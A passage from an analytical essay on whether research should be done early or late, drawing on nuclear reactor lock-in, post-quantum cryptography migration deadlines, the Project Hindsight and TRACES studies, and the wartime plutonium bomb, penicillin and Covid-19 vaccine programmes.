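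This can happen without anybody choosing badly, as a made-up example shows. Suppose every doubling in the number of plants built cuts the cost of the next one by 10%. The first plant of design A costs 100 units and the first of design B costs 90, so B is the better design at any given level of experience. But a navy has already paid for sixteen plants of design A, so a power company can buy the next one for about 66, while a plant of design B would cost it 90. Somebody would have to build eight plants of design B before its cost fell to 66, and A would get cheaper still if other companies kept buying it. Each company therefore has good reason to buy A, and they all end up with the worse design.

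A study that proved B's superiority would have been very valuable before the navy placed its orders. After sixteen plants, it would be useful only to a buyer willing to pay for eight expensive ones. But a study done before the navy's orders would have seemed absurdly early to anyone thinking about power stations, because there was no civilian industry yet. The navy had no reason to commission one either, since it was choosing a submarine engine.

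Cowan explains persuasively why light water got ahead, but it is harder to show that the world lost much as a result. Anyone who calls light water inferior is comparing it with designs that never received the same development. Learning also slowed for reasons unrelated to the Navy. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut costs by a constant fraction until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants and discouraged small-scale design experiments. This would have made it harder for any rival to catch up, even if light water had not had a large lead in experience.

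Some research is still useful after a technology is locked in. Once it was clear that light-water reactors would be around for decades, safety researchers knew exactly which design to work on. Engineers could add backup equipment, procedures and training without changing how the reactor works. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma, yet Parson counts its safety record as a success. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the only large accident at a commercial reactor in the United States, exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters, and that the problems of waste and weapons materials remain.

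However, AI Impacts says that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build, and it regards much of that regulation as misguided. Even a much lower figure would be better evidence for Collingridge's claim that late control is expensive than for the stronger claim that it is impossible. Lock-in mainly destroyed the value of research on alternatives to light-water reactors.

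### A deadline that comes before arrival

Encryption has an unusually clear deadline. Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without prior contact and lets people sign documents digitally. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them. No such machine is known to exist, but Google and some other companies say one could arrive as early as 2029, and many experts expect one in the 2030s, according to National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*.

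Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable methods with ones that should resist both kinds of computer. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that the switch would be neither easy nor fast, and that systems meant to keep information confidential for a long time had to switch sooner than others. The usual way of putting his argument is an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break it. There is a problem if

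*x* + *y* > *z*

The surprising term is *x*, the time data must stay secret. It matters because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose medical records must stay secret for 20 years, replacing a hospital's encryption takes 10, and the quantum computer is 15 years away. The first two add up to 30 years, twice the time available. To protect every record, the hospital should have started the replacement 15 years ago and finished it five years ago, and research on the new encryption had to be complete before the replacement began.

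People usually have more time to replace digital signatures. Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* (2026) explains that a forger needs a quantum computer on the day of the forgery, whereas someone who has recorded an encrypted message can wait for one. For a signature that matters only when someone checks it, *x* is zero, so the same hospital could wait another five years before starting to replace its signatures. Its two deadlines are twenty years apart, even though both assume the same quantum computer arriving on the same date.

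### How far the migration has got

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for candidate methods in 2016. It published its first three standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. Governments have since set dates for adopting the new methods, and Live Trading News has collected those dates.

| Who set the date | Most sensitive systems | Overall target |
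|---|---|---|
| United States (federal systems) | End of 2030 for keys, end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | End of 2030 | End of 2035 for medium-risk uses |
| G7 (financial sector, not binding) | 2030 to 2032 | 2035 |

The American dates for sensitive systems come from an executive order of June 2026. The order, reproduced in Embedded Computing Design's *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412* (2026), cites the risk that adversaries are collecting information now to decrypt later. The previous goal, set in 2022, was to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. In October 2026, NIST published its final plan for retiring the old methods, which it will discourage after 2030 and disallow under its standards after 2035.

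Most of the replacement work still lies ahead. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* reports that a White House memorandum issued days after the order gave federal agencies 120 days to write their migration plans, and that the first phase consists largely of finding out which systems need replacing. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agencies hadn't prepared adequately and, for example, hadn't fully identified their vulnerable systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026), NIST says earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years and the new deadlines "leave little margin".

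For some information it is already too late. If the quantum computer arrives in 2035, a message recorded in 2028 that must stay secret for ten years will be readable three years too soon, unless the sender had already switched to quantum-resistant encryption. If it arrives in 2029, messages that must stay secret for ten years will be readable too soon if they were recorded after 2019, five years before the first standards existed. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that even the 2031 deadline was "way too late". Whether she is right depends on when the computer arrives, which nobody knows, and on how long the information must stay secret, which is much longer for a spy's identity than for a password that changes every month.

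### What the early candidates were worth

Starting early is also risky, because the chosen method may turn out to be weak. Two prominent candidates failed in 2022. In February the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack on Rainbow, a signature method that had reached the final round of NIST's competition. The attack could recover a key of the smallest proposed size in a weekend on a laptop. That summer, two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, in 62 minutes, as Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* recounts. Neither attack needed a quantum computer. An organisation that had relied on either method alone would have been less safe than if it had done nothing.

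Rainbow dated from 2005 and the idea behind SIKE from 2011, so surviving for years did not guarantee that a scheme was safe. But both failed before NIST had standardized them, when a failure does little harm. The competition gave people a reason to attack the candidates and time to do it.

Suppose 40% of new methods have a fatal flaw, and each year of serious attack has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that exists. A method chosen immediately has a 40% chance of being flawed, compared with 10% for one that has survived eight years of attack. Most of this benefit comes from the attacks rather than the passing of time. The SIKE attack relied on a theorem published in 1997, so in principle somebody could have found the attack as soon as the method appeared. More researchers looking for weaknesses might have found it in three years instead of eleven.

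Cryptographers can also limit the damage from a bad choice by using an old and a new method together, which NIST compares to putting two padlocks on one door. If the new method fails as SIKE did, the old one still protects against attacks from ordinary computers. The White House memorandum also requires new applications to use software libraries designed to make changing algorithms easier. Collingridge would have recognised both measures as ways of keeping a decision reversible. Croy's objection is weaker here than it was for the car, because cryptographers know what a failure would look like and can estimate the cost of a second method.

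Neither measure helps with messages that somebody has already recorded. Replacing a company's software doesn't change the encryption on copies that other people hold, so those copies keep the method the company first chose.

NIST took about eight years to produce its first standards, and earlier migrations took 10 to 20 years. At that pace, the standards effort would have had to start between roughly 1997 and 2007 to protect information that must stay secret for ten years against a machine that arrives in 2035. Shor's result was already known by then, so the nature of the threat was clear. But NIST's new standard for agreeing on keys is based on a mathematical problem that goes back to work by Oded Regev in 2005. A competition that opened in 1997 and took eight years would have had to choose its winner just as that work appeared.

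## When was the research behind past innovations done?

NIST published its standard for agreeing on keys nineteen years after the mathematical work it grew out of, but that is only one case. In the 1960s, two American agencies tried to measure such lags more systematically by tracing finished innovations back to the research behind them. The Department of Defense found that most of the useful research was recent and aimed at a known problem, while the National Science Foundation found that most of it was decades old and done with no particular use in mind.

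### How Project Hindsight worked

The Department of Defense set up Project Hindsight in 1965 to find out which kinds of research had led to better weapons. Its staff chose twenty systems from the years after the Second World War, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a radar, a howitzer and a cargo plane. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), explains how they worked backwards from each system.

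Each team of scientists and engineers began by looking for science or technology that its system's predecessor didn't have. They asked the engineer who had used each new idea where it came from, then asked the person he named, and so on until they reached the originator. Each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, counted as one event. The teams documented 710 events and thought an exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

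They classed 91% of the 710 events as technology and 9% as science. "Technology" here includes new designs and manufacturing methods, which they elsewhere class as engineering. In 98% of the roughly 64 scientific events, the scientist had a practical problem in mind, so only one or two events came from curiosity alone.

The department funded about \$10 billion of research between 1945 and 1963, and everybody else in the country funded about \$6 billion. Yet 94% of the events came from work the department had funded directly or indirectly. Per dollar, its research was about nine times as likely to end up in one of the weapons. This suggests that knowing what the research is for makes a large difference. However, weapons were always likely to draw on weapons research, and the people who traced the events worked for the department.

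### Research that came after the design

According to the Hindsight team, 67% of the new knowledge was available before the engineers needed it. But for some systems, much of the research took place after engineering development had begun, including 41% of the research events behind the Lance battlefield missile and 60% of those behind the Minuteman II intercontinental missile.

Nobody had planned to do research during development. Lance, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 cargo plane went into development only after assurances that the necessary knowledge was in hand, but the dates of the events show that it wasn't. The team attributed this to the way engineers judge a proposed design, which is by extrapolating from their experience of earlier ones. The more advanced the design, the further they have to extrapolate, and when they have been too optimistic, they discover that they need more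 research.

More than 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. This supports one part of the case for late research, which is that people can't work early on a problem nobody has noticed. Some problems became visible only when engineers tried to build the technology.

The peak of events around the start of development is weaker evidence than it looks, because funding also rises then. If a government multiplies a project's research budget by ten in the year it approves the design, useful results will cluster around that year even if each dollar achieves no more than before.

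The Mark 56 and 57 sea mines followed a different pattern. They went through a long prototype stage before engineering development, and their events are spread fairly evenly over the years. The team estimated that projects without such a stage typically entered engineering development with three times as many unsolved problems. They then raised *e* to the power of 3 to get a twentyfold difference in technical risk. That step is hard to justify, but the threefold estimate doesn't depend on it. If that estimate is right, building a rough prototype early can reveal problems that would otherwise stay hidden until the design is nearly fixed.

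A tight schedule can also rule out late research. The Polaris A-1, the first of the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missiles, used surprisingly little new technology. The Hindsight team attributed this partly to a schedule too tight for work with a long lead time. The missile's designers relied on existing knowledge, including pre-1945 methods of launching torpedoes.

### What TRACES found

In 1966, the department showed other agencies a first version of the Hindsight findings. This version concluded that recent undirected science, meaning science with no assigned problem to solve, had contributed very little to the systems studied. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* that the department rewrote the passage after the National Science Foundation and the Office of Science and Technology expressed concern. The new version said that recent science had contributed most when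 it was aimed at something.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of science that isn't, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. TRACES came out in 1968 and covered five civilian innovations:

- magnetic ferrites, compounds used in early computer memory
- the video tape recorder
- the contraceptive pill
- the electron microscope
- matrix isolation, a way of studying reactive molecules by trapping them in a frozen, inert solid

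The researchers traced events back as far as the 1850s. They divided the events into non-mission research, done for the sake of understanding; mission-oriented research, done with a specific application in mind; and development. About 70% of the events were non-mission research. The history of ferrites, for example, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and runs through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, with many years between some steps. The number of events peaked in the 1930s, and computer makers first used ferrites commercially in the early 1950s.

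*Where Does Innovation Come From?*, a 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, compares the two studies and gives cumulative figures from a chart in TRACES. It reports that 30% of non-mission events had happened by thirty years before an innovation, 70% by twenty years before, and 85% by ten years before. For mission-oriented events, the figures were 22%, 38% and 62%.

| Time before the innovation | Non-mission events | Mission-oriented events |
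|---|---|---|
| More than 30 years | 30% | 22% |
| 30 to 20 years | 40% | 16% |
| 20 to 10 years | 15% | 24% |
| Last 10 years | 15% | 38% |

The figures fit TRACES's own finding that non-mission events were most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. If events were spread evenly within each decade, the median non-mission event came about 25 years before the innovation and the median mission-oriented event about 15 years before.

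Across all kinds of research, between 22% and 40% of events happened in the ten years before the innovation. The lower figure comes from assuming that development events had the same timing as mission-oriented ones, and the higher one from assuming that everything outside non-mission research was development and happened in that decade. At least 49% of all events happened twenty years or more before the innovation.

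### What the figures mean for late work

The non-mission events in TRACES show that old science often proves useful for things the researchers never thought of. The crystal chemists of 1895, for example, weren't working on computer memory, and nobody at the time could have asked them to. These events are weak evidence on whether somebody who wants to influence a particular future technology should start research on it 25 years ahead.

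The mission-oriented events are a better guide because those researchers had an application in mind, though not always the one TRACES was tracing. At first sight, these events favour late work, since 38% of them occurred in the last ten years before the innovation, compared with 16% in the decade from 30 to 20 years before it.

However, the number of researchers was growing too. If it doubled every 15 years, there would have been about 2.5 times as many researchers in the last decade as in the decade twenty years earlier. They produced about 2.4 times as many events, so a researcher would have been about equally likely to contribute in either decade. The Hindsight team thought that the number of American scientists had roughly quadrupled between 1945 and 1963, which means it doubled about every nine years. At that rate, a researcher in the earlier decade would have been about twice as likely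 to contribute as one in the last decade.

These growth rates are rough, and mission-oriented research may have grown faster than science as a whole. Still, the calculation shows that the apparent advantage of late work in TRACES could be due entirely to growth in the number of researchers.

The same problem affects Hindsight. The military's yearly spending on this kind of research rose from about \$115 million at the start of the period to \$1.5 billion in 1963. If every dollar had been equally productive, 1963 would have produced thirteen times as many events as the first year, so finding mostly recent events doesn't show that recent research was better value. There is also a bias against recent research, since work from the early 1960s had hardly any time to get into weapons that were already being designed.

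### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how far back the researchers looked. If a weapon's predecessor already used a cruder form of a technology, the Hindsight teams traced the technology back only to the predecessor's development, which was usually after 1945. They accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935 but nothing older, so crystal chemistry from 1895 could not have counted as a Hindsight event.

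Older science did contribute to the innovations Hindsight studied. Fewer than 16% of its technological events drew on science from after 1935. The rest used nineteenth-century theory, trial and error, or inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Engineers had learned the basic laws of physics as students, and many of the reference books they used most were at least fifteen years old. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of this whole base of knowledge, which the study hadn't tried to measure.

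The article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine defends the shorter window. It argues that if older research had mattered much to these weapons, the number of events in the charts should rise towards the early edge of the window. Instead, the number falls steadily beyond about five years before development. This argument assumes that the teams searched every year equally thoroughly. But their rule about predecessors removed many of the older events, and their interviewees probably remembered recent work better. Both would produce the same decline.

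The article's point about what the two studies covered is more convincing. Hindsight looked at upgrades, such as the step from Minuteman I to Minuteman II, whereas TRACES looked at things that were new to the world. Basic science may matter a great deal for the first version of a technology and much less for later ones. If so, Hindsight is mostly evidence about research on technologies that have already arrived in some form, and TRACES is more relevant to technologies that don't exist yet.

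Hindsight and TRACES also classified research differently. TRACES had no common set of rules as detailed as Hindsight's, and a different team classified the events for each innovation. A new material might be classed as technology in one study and non-mission research in the other. TRACES also counted events only up to the point of innovation, so it missed any later engineering. Each agency's study justified the kind of research that agency paid for, which is a reason to be careful with both.

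### Later measures of the lag

By Hindsight's direct estimates, basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a system under development, while some undirected research took twenty years or more.

Later researchers could use databases instead of interviews. In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. They found that 61% of the patents linked back to at least one article, and 80% of the articles that had been cited at least once linked forward to a patent. These links were usually indirect, two to four citations long. This counts against the idea that most science has no connection to technology, though a citation doesn't show that the inventor needed the earlier work.

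The best-known figure, 17 years, comes from medicine. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed attempts to measure how long medical research takes to benefit patients. Several estimates were around 17 years, but the studies used different start and end points, so the agreement means less than it seems to. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) found a longer lag for 32 treatments that had become prominent. The median time from the first description of a treatment to the first highly cited study claiming that it worked was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 14 to 44 years.

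A long lag between research and its use may overstate how early the research had to be done, because the lag can include years when nobody was working on the next step. If nobody works on a drug for 12 of the 17 years between the research and its use, the research could have been done 12 years later without delaying treatment for any patient. An average lag doesn't show how many of the years were idle.

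### The research that led nowhere

All these tracing studies begin with something that worked. They find the early research that proved useful but miss early research on designs that lost out to others, which is the waste Ord predicts in his argument about nearsightedness. They also miss late research that failed.

Two hypothetical fields show how much the number of unused projects matters. In the first, researchers carry out 100 projects twenty years before a technology arrives and 100 more five years before, and the technology uses 5 of the early projects and 30 of the late ones. The second field has the same number of late projects, and 30 are again used, but it has only 10 early projects, of which 5 are used. Tracing either technology backwards would turn up 5 early projects and 30 late ones. Yet a late project was six times as likely as an early one to be useful in the first field, while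 an early project was more likely to be useful in the second (50% versus 30%).

Hindsight gives a rough idea of how much research such tracing leaves out. The team estimated that the research behind its twenty weapons cost about \$600 million, out of the \$10 billion the department spent. Some of the other 94% went into other weapons and some presumably came to nothing, but the study doesn't show how much came to nothing, or whether that research was mostly early or late.

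It can be hard to tell whether research has failed. The Air Force cancelled its Navaho missile in 1957, but the Hindsight team repeatedly found that research for Navaho had gone into other weapons. That research would have looked wasted to anyone who judged it by whether Navaho entered service.

The alternative is to start with the research and follow it forwards. A 2003 study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed 101 articles, published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, that claimed a finding with clear medical promise. By 2002, five of the findings had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those treatments was widely used. That is a success rate of 5% after about two decades. Tracing the five treatments backwards would have left out the other articles and made early research look like a reliable source of new medicine. To settle the question of timing,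 though, we would also need the success rate of comparable research done closer to the point of use.

### Are all events equal?

Most of Hindsight's percentages give every event equal weight. The team defended this by arguing that the transistor would have been little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors had been large and leaky and the power had come from lead batteries. A weapon needs all of its parts, so they thought it reasonable to treat the advances behind those parts as equally valuable.

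The philosopher Kreilkamp, who worked at the National Science Foundation, objected to this, and the article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine calls the objection fair. The transistor changed what engineers could build in almost every field. But the transistor and its solid-state relatives were one of only two cases the Hindsight team found in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way of doing something. The other was the thermal battery. More often, scientists explained a process that engineers were already using.

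Counting events is also misleading when comparing weapons. Five to seven events accounted for all the improvement in the howitzer, while the step from Minuteman I to Minuteman II took about fifty. The average event therefore represents a much larger share of the howitzer's improvement than of the missile's. If a few early events matter far more than the rest, a technology could have got most of its value from early work even when a study finds that 90% of the events were recent.

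### Dates without marginal values

Even with perfect weights, we wouldn't know what an extra researcher-year would have been worth at each date. Suppose a missile needed 100 advances, and 99 were ready by 1955 and the last by 1960. An extra researcher in 1957 could have made the missile ready sooner by working on the last advance. Finishing any of the others a year earlier wouldn't have changed when the missile was ready, even though it couldn't fly without them.

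This makes late work look better, because the last advance to be ready is by definition a late one. But it may have been late only because it depended on a chain of earlier steps (serial depth). If each step began as soon as the previous one ended, saving a year on the first step would have brought the missile forward as much as saving a year on the last. But if the intermediate results sat unused for years, as some of those behind ferrites seem to have, saving a year at the start would only have left them unused for longer.

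The tracing studies record when each step happened, but usually not whether anybody was waiting for it. The Hindsight team came closest to recording this with Lance and Minuteman II, where development was already under way and engineers needed answers to continue. An extra researcher at that point probably saved time. The same researcher might have saved more by starting five years earlier, but only if somebody could have known what to work on. For at least part of that research, the engineers had believed there was nothing left to find out.

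## In which cases did research at the last stage decide the outcome?

Like the Lance missile's engineers, physicists at Los Alamos discovered midway through development that they still had research to do. This was in 1944, and much more was at stake. Their plutonium bomb, penicillin and the Covid-19 vaccines are among the best-known cases of late research deciding an outcome. For each, it helps to ask what people already knew, what the late research changed, which earlier work it made useless, and what would have happened without it.

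### The plutonium bomb

By early 1943 physicists expected that both uranium-235 and plutonium-239 could sustain an explosive chain reaction if enough of either was brought together. The simplest way to do this was to fire one piece into another down a gun barrel. Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bombs, planned a uranium gun called Little Boy and a plutonium gun called Thin Man. A small group also studied *implosion*, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it until the chain reaction starts. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023) describes implosion as a lower-priority backup programme.

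A gun-type bomb fails if a stray neutron starts the reaction before the two pieces have fully met. Plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons. The first samples, made in a particle accelerator, did this rarely enough for a gun to work. But plutonium made in a reactor contains more plutonium-240, which splits on its own far more often. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned about this, according to the US Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, but nobody knew how bad it would be. In the spring and summer of 1944, Emilio Segrè measured reactor-made plutonium and found that it split on its own five times as often as expected, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

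A made-up example shows why speed was the solution. Suppose the designers had expected a 20% chance that a stray neutron would ruin the explosion. Five times as many neutrons would reduce the chance of success from 80% to 33% (0.8⁵). If implosion brought the plutonium together a hundred times as fast, the chance of failure would drop to about 1%, even with the extra neutrons.

The laboratory gave up on Thin Man on 17 July 1944. Three days later its director, Robert Oppenheimer, gave implosion "all possible priority", and by mid-August he had set up two new divisions to work on it (Carr 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). The first implosion bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, just under a year after the laboratory gave up on Thin Man.

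The scientists could not have learned much of what they needed any earlier, because in 1941 there was no plutonium metal to study. Late in 1943 they had only micrograms of it, and their density measurements ranged from 13 to more than 22 grams per cubic centimetre (Martz, Freibert and Clark, *The Taming of Plutonium*, 2021). In March 1944 two metallurgists made the first piece visible to the naked eye, which weighed 20 milligrams. By early 1945 the metallurgists knew that plutonium has at least five solid phases, and their density figures were within 0.1 grams per cubic centimetre of today's. They had also found that adding gallium stabilised a phase that was soft enough to shape.

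The change of design made some earlier work useless. Engineers had spent over a year on Thin Man and had dropped dummy versions from aircraft. Chemists had been trying to reduce the lightest impurities, which also produce stray neutrons, to a few parts in ten million. They had nearly succeeded when the laboratory abandoned Thin Man and relaxed the limits. Martz and colleagues still call the experience valuable, because it showed that the chemists could almost certainly make kilograms of plutonium pure enough for the new design. Much of the research on guns also applied to Little Boy.

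Late research on implosion decided how many atomic bombs the United States had in 1945, but not whether it had any. In August 1944, General Leslie Groves presented a timetable with one uranium gun bomb, which did not need implosion, by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year. With implosion, the Americans also dropped a plutonium bomb three days after the uranium one, and another was on its way when Japan surrendered. Historians disagree about whether the extra bomb shortened the war.

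An extra researcher-year on implosion in late 1944 was probably very valuable, partly because so much else was ready. Reactors at Hanford in Washington State were about to produce plutonium that nobody could use without a working implosion design. Los Alamos already had hundreds of scientists, whom Oppenheimer could move between problems within weeks. This illustrates Ord's point that recruiting people early can be safer than committing early to a particular solution.

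The small implosion group had also been useful, although at first it struggled to make the material collapse evenly. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested that a much faster collapse would help and would make extreme purification unnecessary. So when the gun failed, the laboratory already knew what to try. This supports keeping a few people on a second design while most work on the favoured one, which is close to what Croy recommended.

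### Penicillin

American doctors also got penicillin in large amounts only near the end of the war. Alexander Fleming had noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and by 1941 researchers at Oxford had purified enough of its active substance, penicillin, to begin treating a patient. He improved, but nobody could yet make penicillin on a useful scale, and he died after the supply ran out.

That year the American government set up the Committee on Medical Research to fund and coordinate work on military medicine. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, found that the committee had signed about 570 research contracts by 1945, worth around \$400 million in today's money. This was roughly the cost of four hours of the war, and about 5% of its parent agency's spending.

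For penicillin, the committee mostly coordinated other people's work. It persuaded firms to take part, passed information between them and a government laboratory, and paid for clinical trials. Researchers looked for more productive strains of the mould and better conditions for growing them, while firms learned to ferment the mould in industrial quantities. Pfizer, for example, had little experience with drugs but had used fermentation for years to make citric acid. By 1944 the country was producing enough penicillin for its armed forces, and by 1945 enough for civilians too.

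The committee also spent heavily on trying to make penicillin chemically, without the mould. At the start of the war it thought this method was more likely to lead to mass production, but the attempt failed. So experts favoured the wrong method even three or four years before large-scale production, when the substance was known and patients were waiting. It helped that the government had funded more than one method.

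The chemists learned things from this failure that helped others synthesise penicillins in the 1950s. Fermentation had meanwhile succeeded, so the synthetic route was not needed for the war.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the wartime programme. In the American forces, the ratio of deaths from disease to deaths from injury fell from 1.02 in the First World War to 0.07 in the Second, but the 1918 influenza pandemic had inflated the earlier figure, and sulfa drugs, insecticides and better hygiene also helped soldiers survive. Firms would presumably have learned to mass-produce penicillin eventually, since it was so valuable. The programme made this happen during the war, when many wounded people needed it.

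Penicillin is therefore a poor argument for waiting. People could have looked for better strains and fermentation methods in the 1930s, but hardly anyone did. If somebody had paid for this work in 1933, patients might have had penicillin years earlier. The tools would have been worse, but citric acid makers were already using industrial fermentation. Penicillin was delayed mainly by a lack of money and organisation, unlike the plutonium research, where scientists had to wait for their material.

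### Late for the war, early for what followed

Penicillin was the programme's great success, but Gross and Sampat call its overall wartime record "mixed". The search for new malaria drugs covered more than 14,000 compounds, yet the army ended up relying on an existing drug, atabrine. Another compound, chloroquine, attracted attention too late to help in the war but became a revolutionary malaria treatment soon afterwards.

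To measure the longer-term effects, Gross and Sampat sorted the committee's contracts and millions of scientific publications from 1930 to 1970 by subject. They then compared the growth of subjects that had at least one contract with the growth of those that had none.

| What they measured | Estimated difference for areas or firms the programme supported |
|---|---|
| Publications in subjects little studied before the war | 50–100% more a year, lasting until at least 1970 |
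| Publications in established subjects | Rapid growth in the war, back to the 1940 level by 1970 |
| New drugs, by type of drug | One or two more a year in the 1950s |
| New drugs, by firm | About one more a year at the peak |
| Coverage in a leading medical textbook | 20–30% more by the early 1950s |

The committee might have picked subjects that were about to grow anyway. This is less likely for the little-studied subjects, which Gross and Sampat found had barely been growing before 1940. The established subjects had been growing, so their wartime rise is weaker evidence. War might also stimulate medical research without such a programme, but a similar comparison for the medical problems of the First World War showed little sign of this. These checks help, but they can't show how fast antibiotics research would have grown without the war.

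If the estimates are even roughly right, much of the value of this last-minute research came after the emergency it was meant for. The work on chloroquine came too late to help soldiers in 1944, but it was done before patients needed it in 1950. Judging the programme only by what it delivered before the surrender would have undervalued it, and the same could be true of other rushed projects that miss their deadlines.

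### Covid-19 vaccines

In January 2020, scientists already knew roughly what a vaccine against the new coronavirus should do. Coronaviruses enter cells using a surface protein called the *spike*, and antibodies that stick to the spike can stop them from doing so. Researchers had learned this from SARS, which broke out in 2002, and MERS, which doctors first identified in 2012.

The spike changes shape when the virus enters a cell. The best antibodies recognise the shape it has beforehand, but a spike made in the laboratory tends to flip into the later shape. In 2017 a team that included Barney Graham and Jason McLellan published a way to stop the MERS spike from doing this. They replaced two of the protein's building blocks with proline, which is stiffer and holds the spike in its earlier shape. Mice given the altered spike produced better antibodies. Graham and McLellan had used a similar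 approach in 2013 on RSV, a virus that infects the lungs.

Moderna and the American government's vaccine researchers used the same two changes for Covid-19. Their vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, to make a patient's cells produce the spike protein.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists' genome sequence is public | |
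| 13 January | Design of the vaccine is final | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 63 |
| 27 July | Main trial of 30,000 people begins | 133 |
| 16 November | Moderna announces first results | 112 |
| 18 December | US regulator authorises emergency use | 32 |

The design took two of the 342 days. Manufacturing and testing took nearly all the rest, and researchers couldn't have done either before they knew the virus. The trials were therefore the late work that mattered most, because they showed that the vaccine prevented about 94% of symptomatic cases.

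The mRNA technology itself took decades to develop. In 1990, researchers showed that mRNA injected into a mouse's muscle makes the cells there produce a protein. But foreign mRNA also sets off an immune reaction that reduces how much protein cells make. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemically modifying the mRNA largely avoids this reaction. Others developed tiny fat particles that carry RNA into cells, and in 2018 regulators approved the first drug that used them. But until 2020, no regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine for people.

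Results from other manufacturers give some clues about whether the vaccines needed all this earlier work. AstraZeneca used a harmless virus instead of mRNA to deliver the instructions for the spike, and it left the spike unaltered. Its vaccine still prevented about three-quarters of symptomatic cases in an American trial, and Britain authorised it only four weeks after Pfizer's mRNA vaccine. CureVac used mRNA and the stabilised spike, but without the kind of chemical change to the mRNA that Karikó and Weissman had found. Its vaccine prevented just under half of cases.

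The comparison is rough because the vaccines had different doses and faced different variants. But it suggests that without the 2017 work, people would still have had a vaccine by about the end of 2020, though it would probably have been less effective. Without any of the earlier coronavirus research, a vaccine could have taken much longer. In January 2021, more than ten thousand people a day were dying of Covid-19 by official counts alone, so even a month's delay would have mattered.

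The late research also made some recent work useless. The University of Queensland gave up on its COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020 because it caused false positives in HIV tests, and Merck dropped two candidates a month later. The American government had expected some failures, so it committed more than \$10 billion to several vaccines of different types and paid for doses before anyone knew which would work.

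### Was the 2017 work early or late?

Judged by its date, the work on the stabilised spike was late. Moderna's vaccine was in use about three years later, and developing and testing it took almost a year, so the spike research came about two and a half years before it was needed. Someone tracing the vaccine's origins, as the Hindsight teams did with weapons, would probably count the spike work as recent research on a known problem.

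But nobody in 2017 knew there was a deadline in January 2020. The team was working on MERS, and the next dangerous coronavirus might have appeared thirty years later or not at all. Funders have to go by what is known at the time, and on that basis the work was early.

The early research on coronavirus spikes succeeded because it didn't depend on details that nobody could know yet. The spikes of different coronaviruses are similar enough for the same two changes to work in several of them. In the battery example, the equivalent would be a fireproof cabinet that suits any chemistry. Waiting would not have made the research more relevant until the new virus appeared, and by then each week of delay mattered. The case therefore supports choosing early projects that would be useful in many possible versions of the problem, and gives little support to waiting for a clearer view of it.

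The 2017 work also looks better in hindsight than it could have at the time. Scientists have done similar vaccine research on other viruses, such as Nipah, that haven't caused a pandemic. If none of them ever does, that research may prevent few deaths, even if it was just as sensible to do.

### Bush's backlog

Vannevar Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the parent agency of the wartime medical committee. In *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945), his report to President Truman, he argued that medical advances during the war had been possible "only because we had a large backlog of scientific data" from prewar basic research. *The Science Before the War* (Mills and Mills, 2020) extends this argument to the atomic bomb, radar and the computer.

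One account traces the atomic bomb back to 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water. Einstein explained the motion in 1905, which helped persuade scientists that atoms exist, and quantum physics and nuclear physics followed. Brown was not trying to prepare for a war, and neither was George Boole when he published, in 1847, an algebra of logic that computers relied on. Ninety years later, Claude Shannon showed that it also describes electrical switches.

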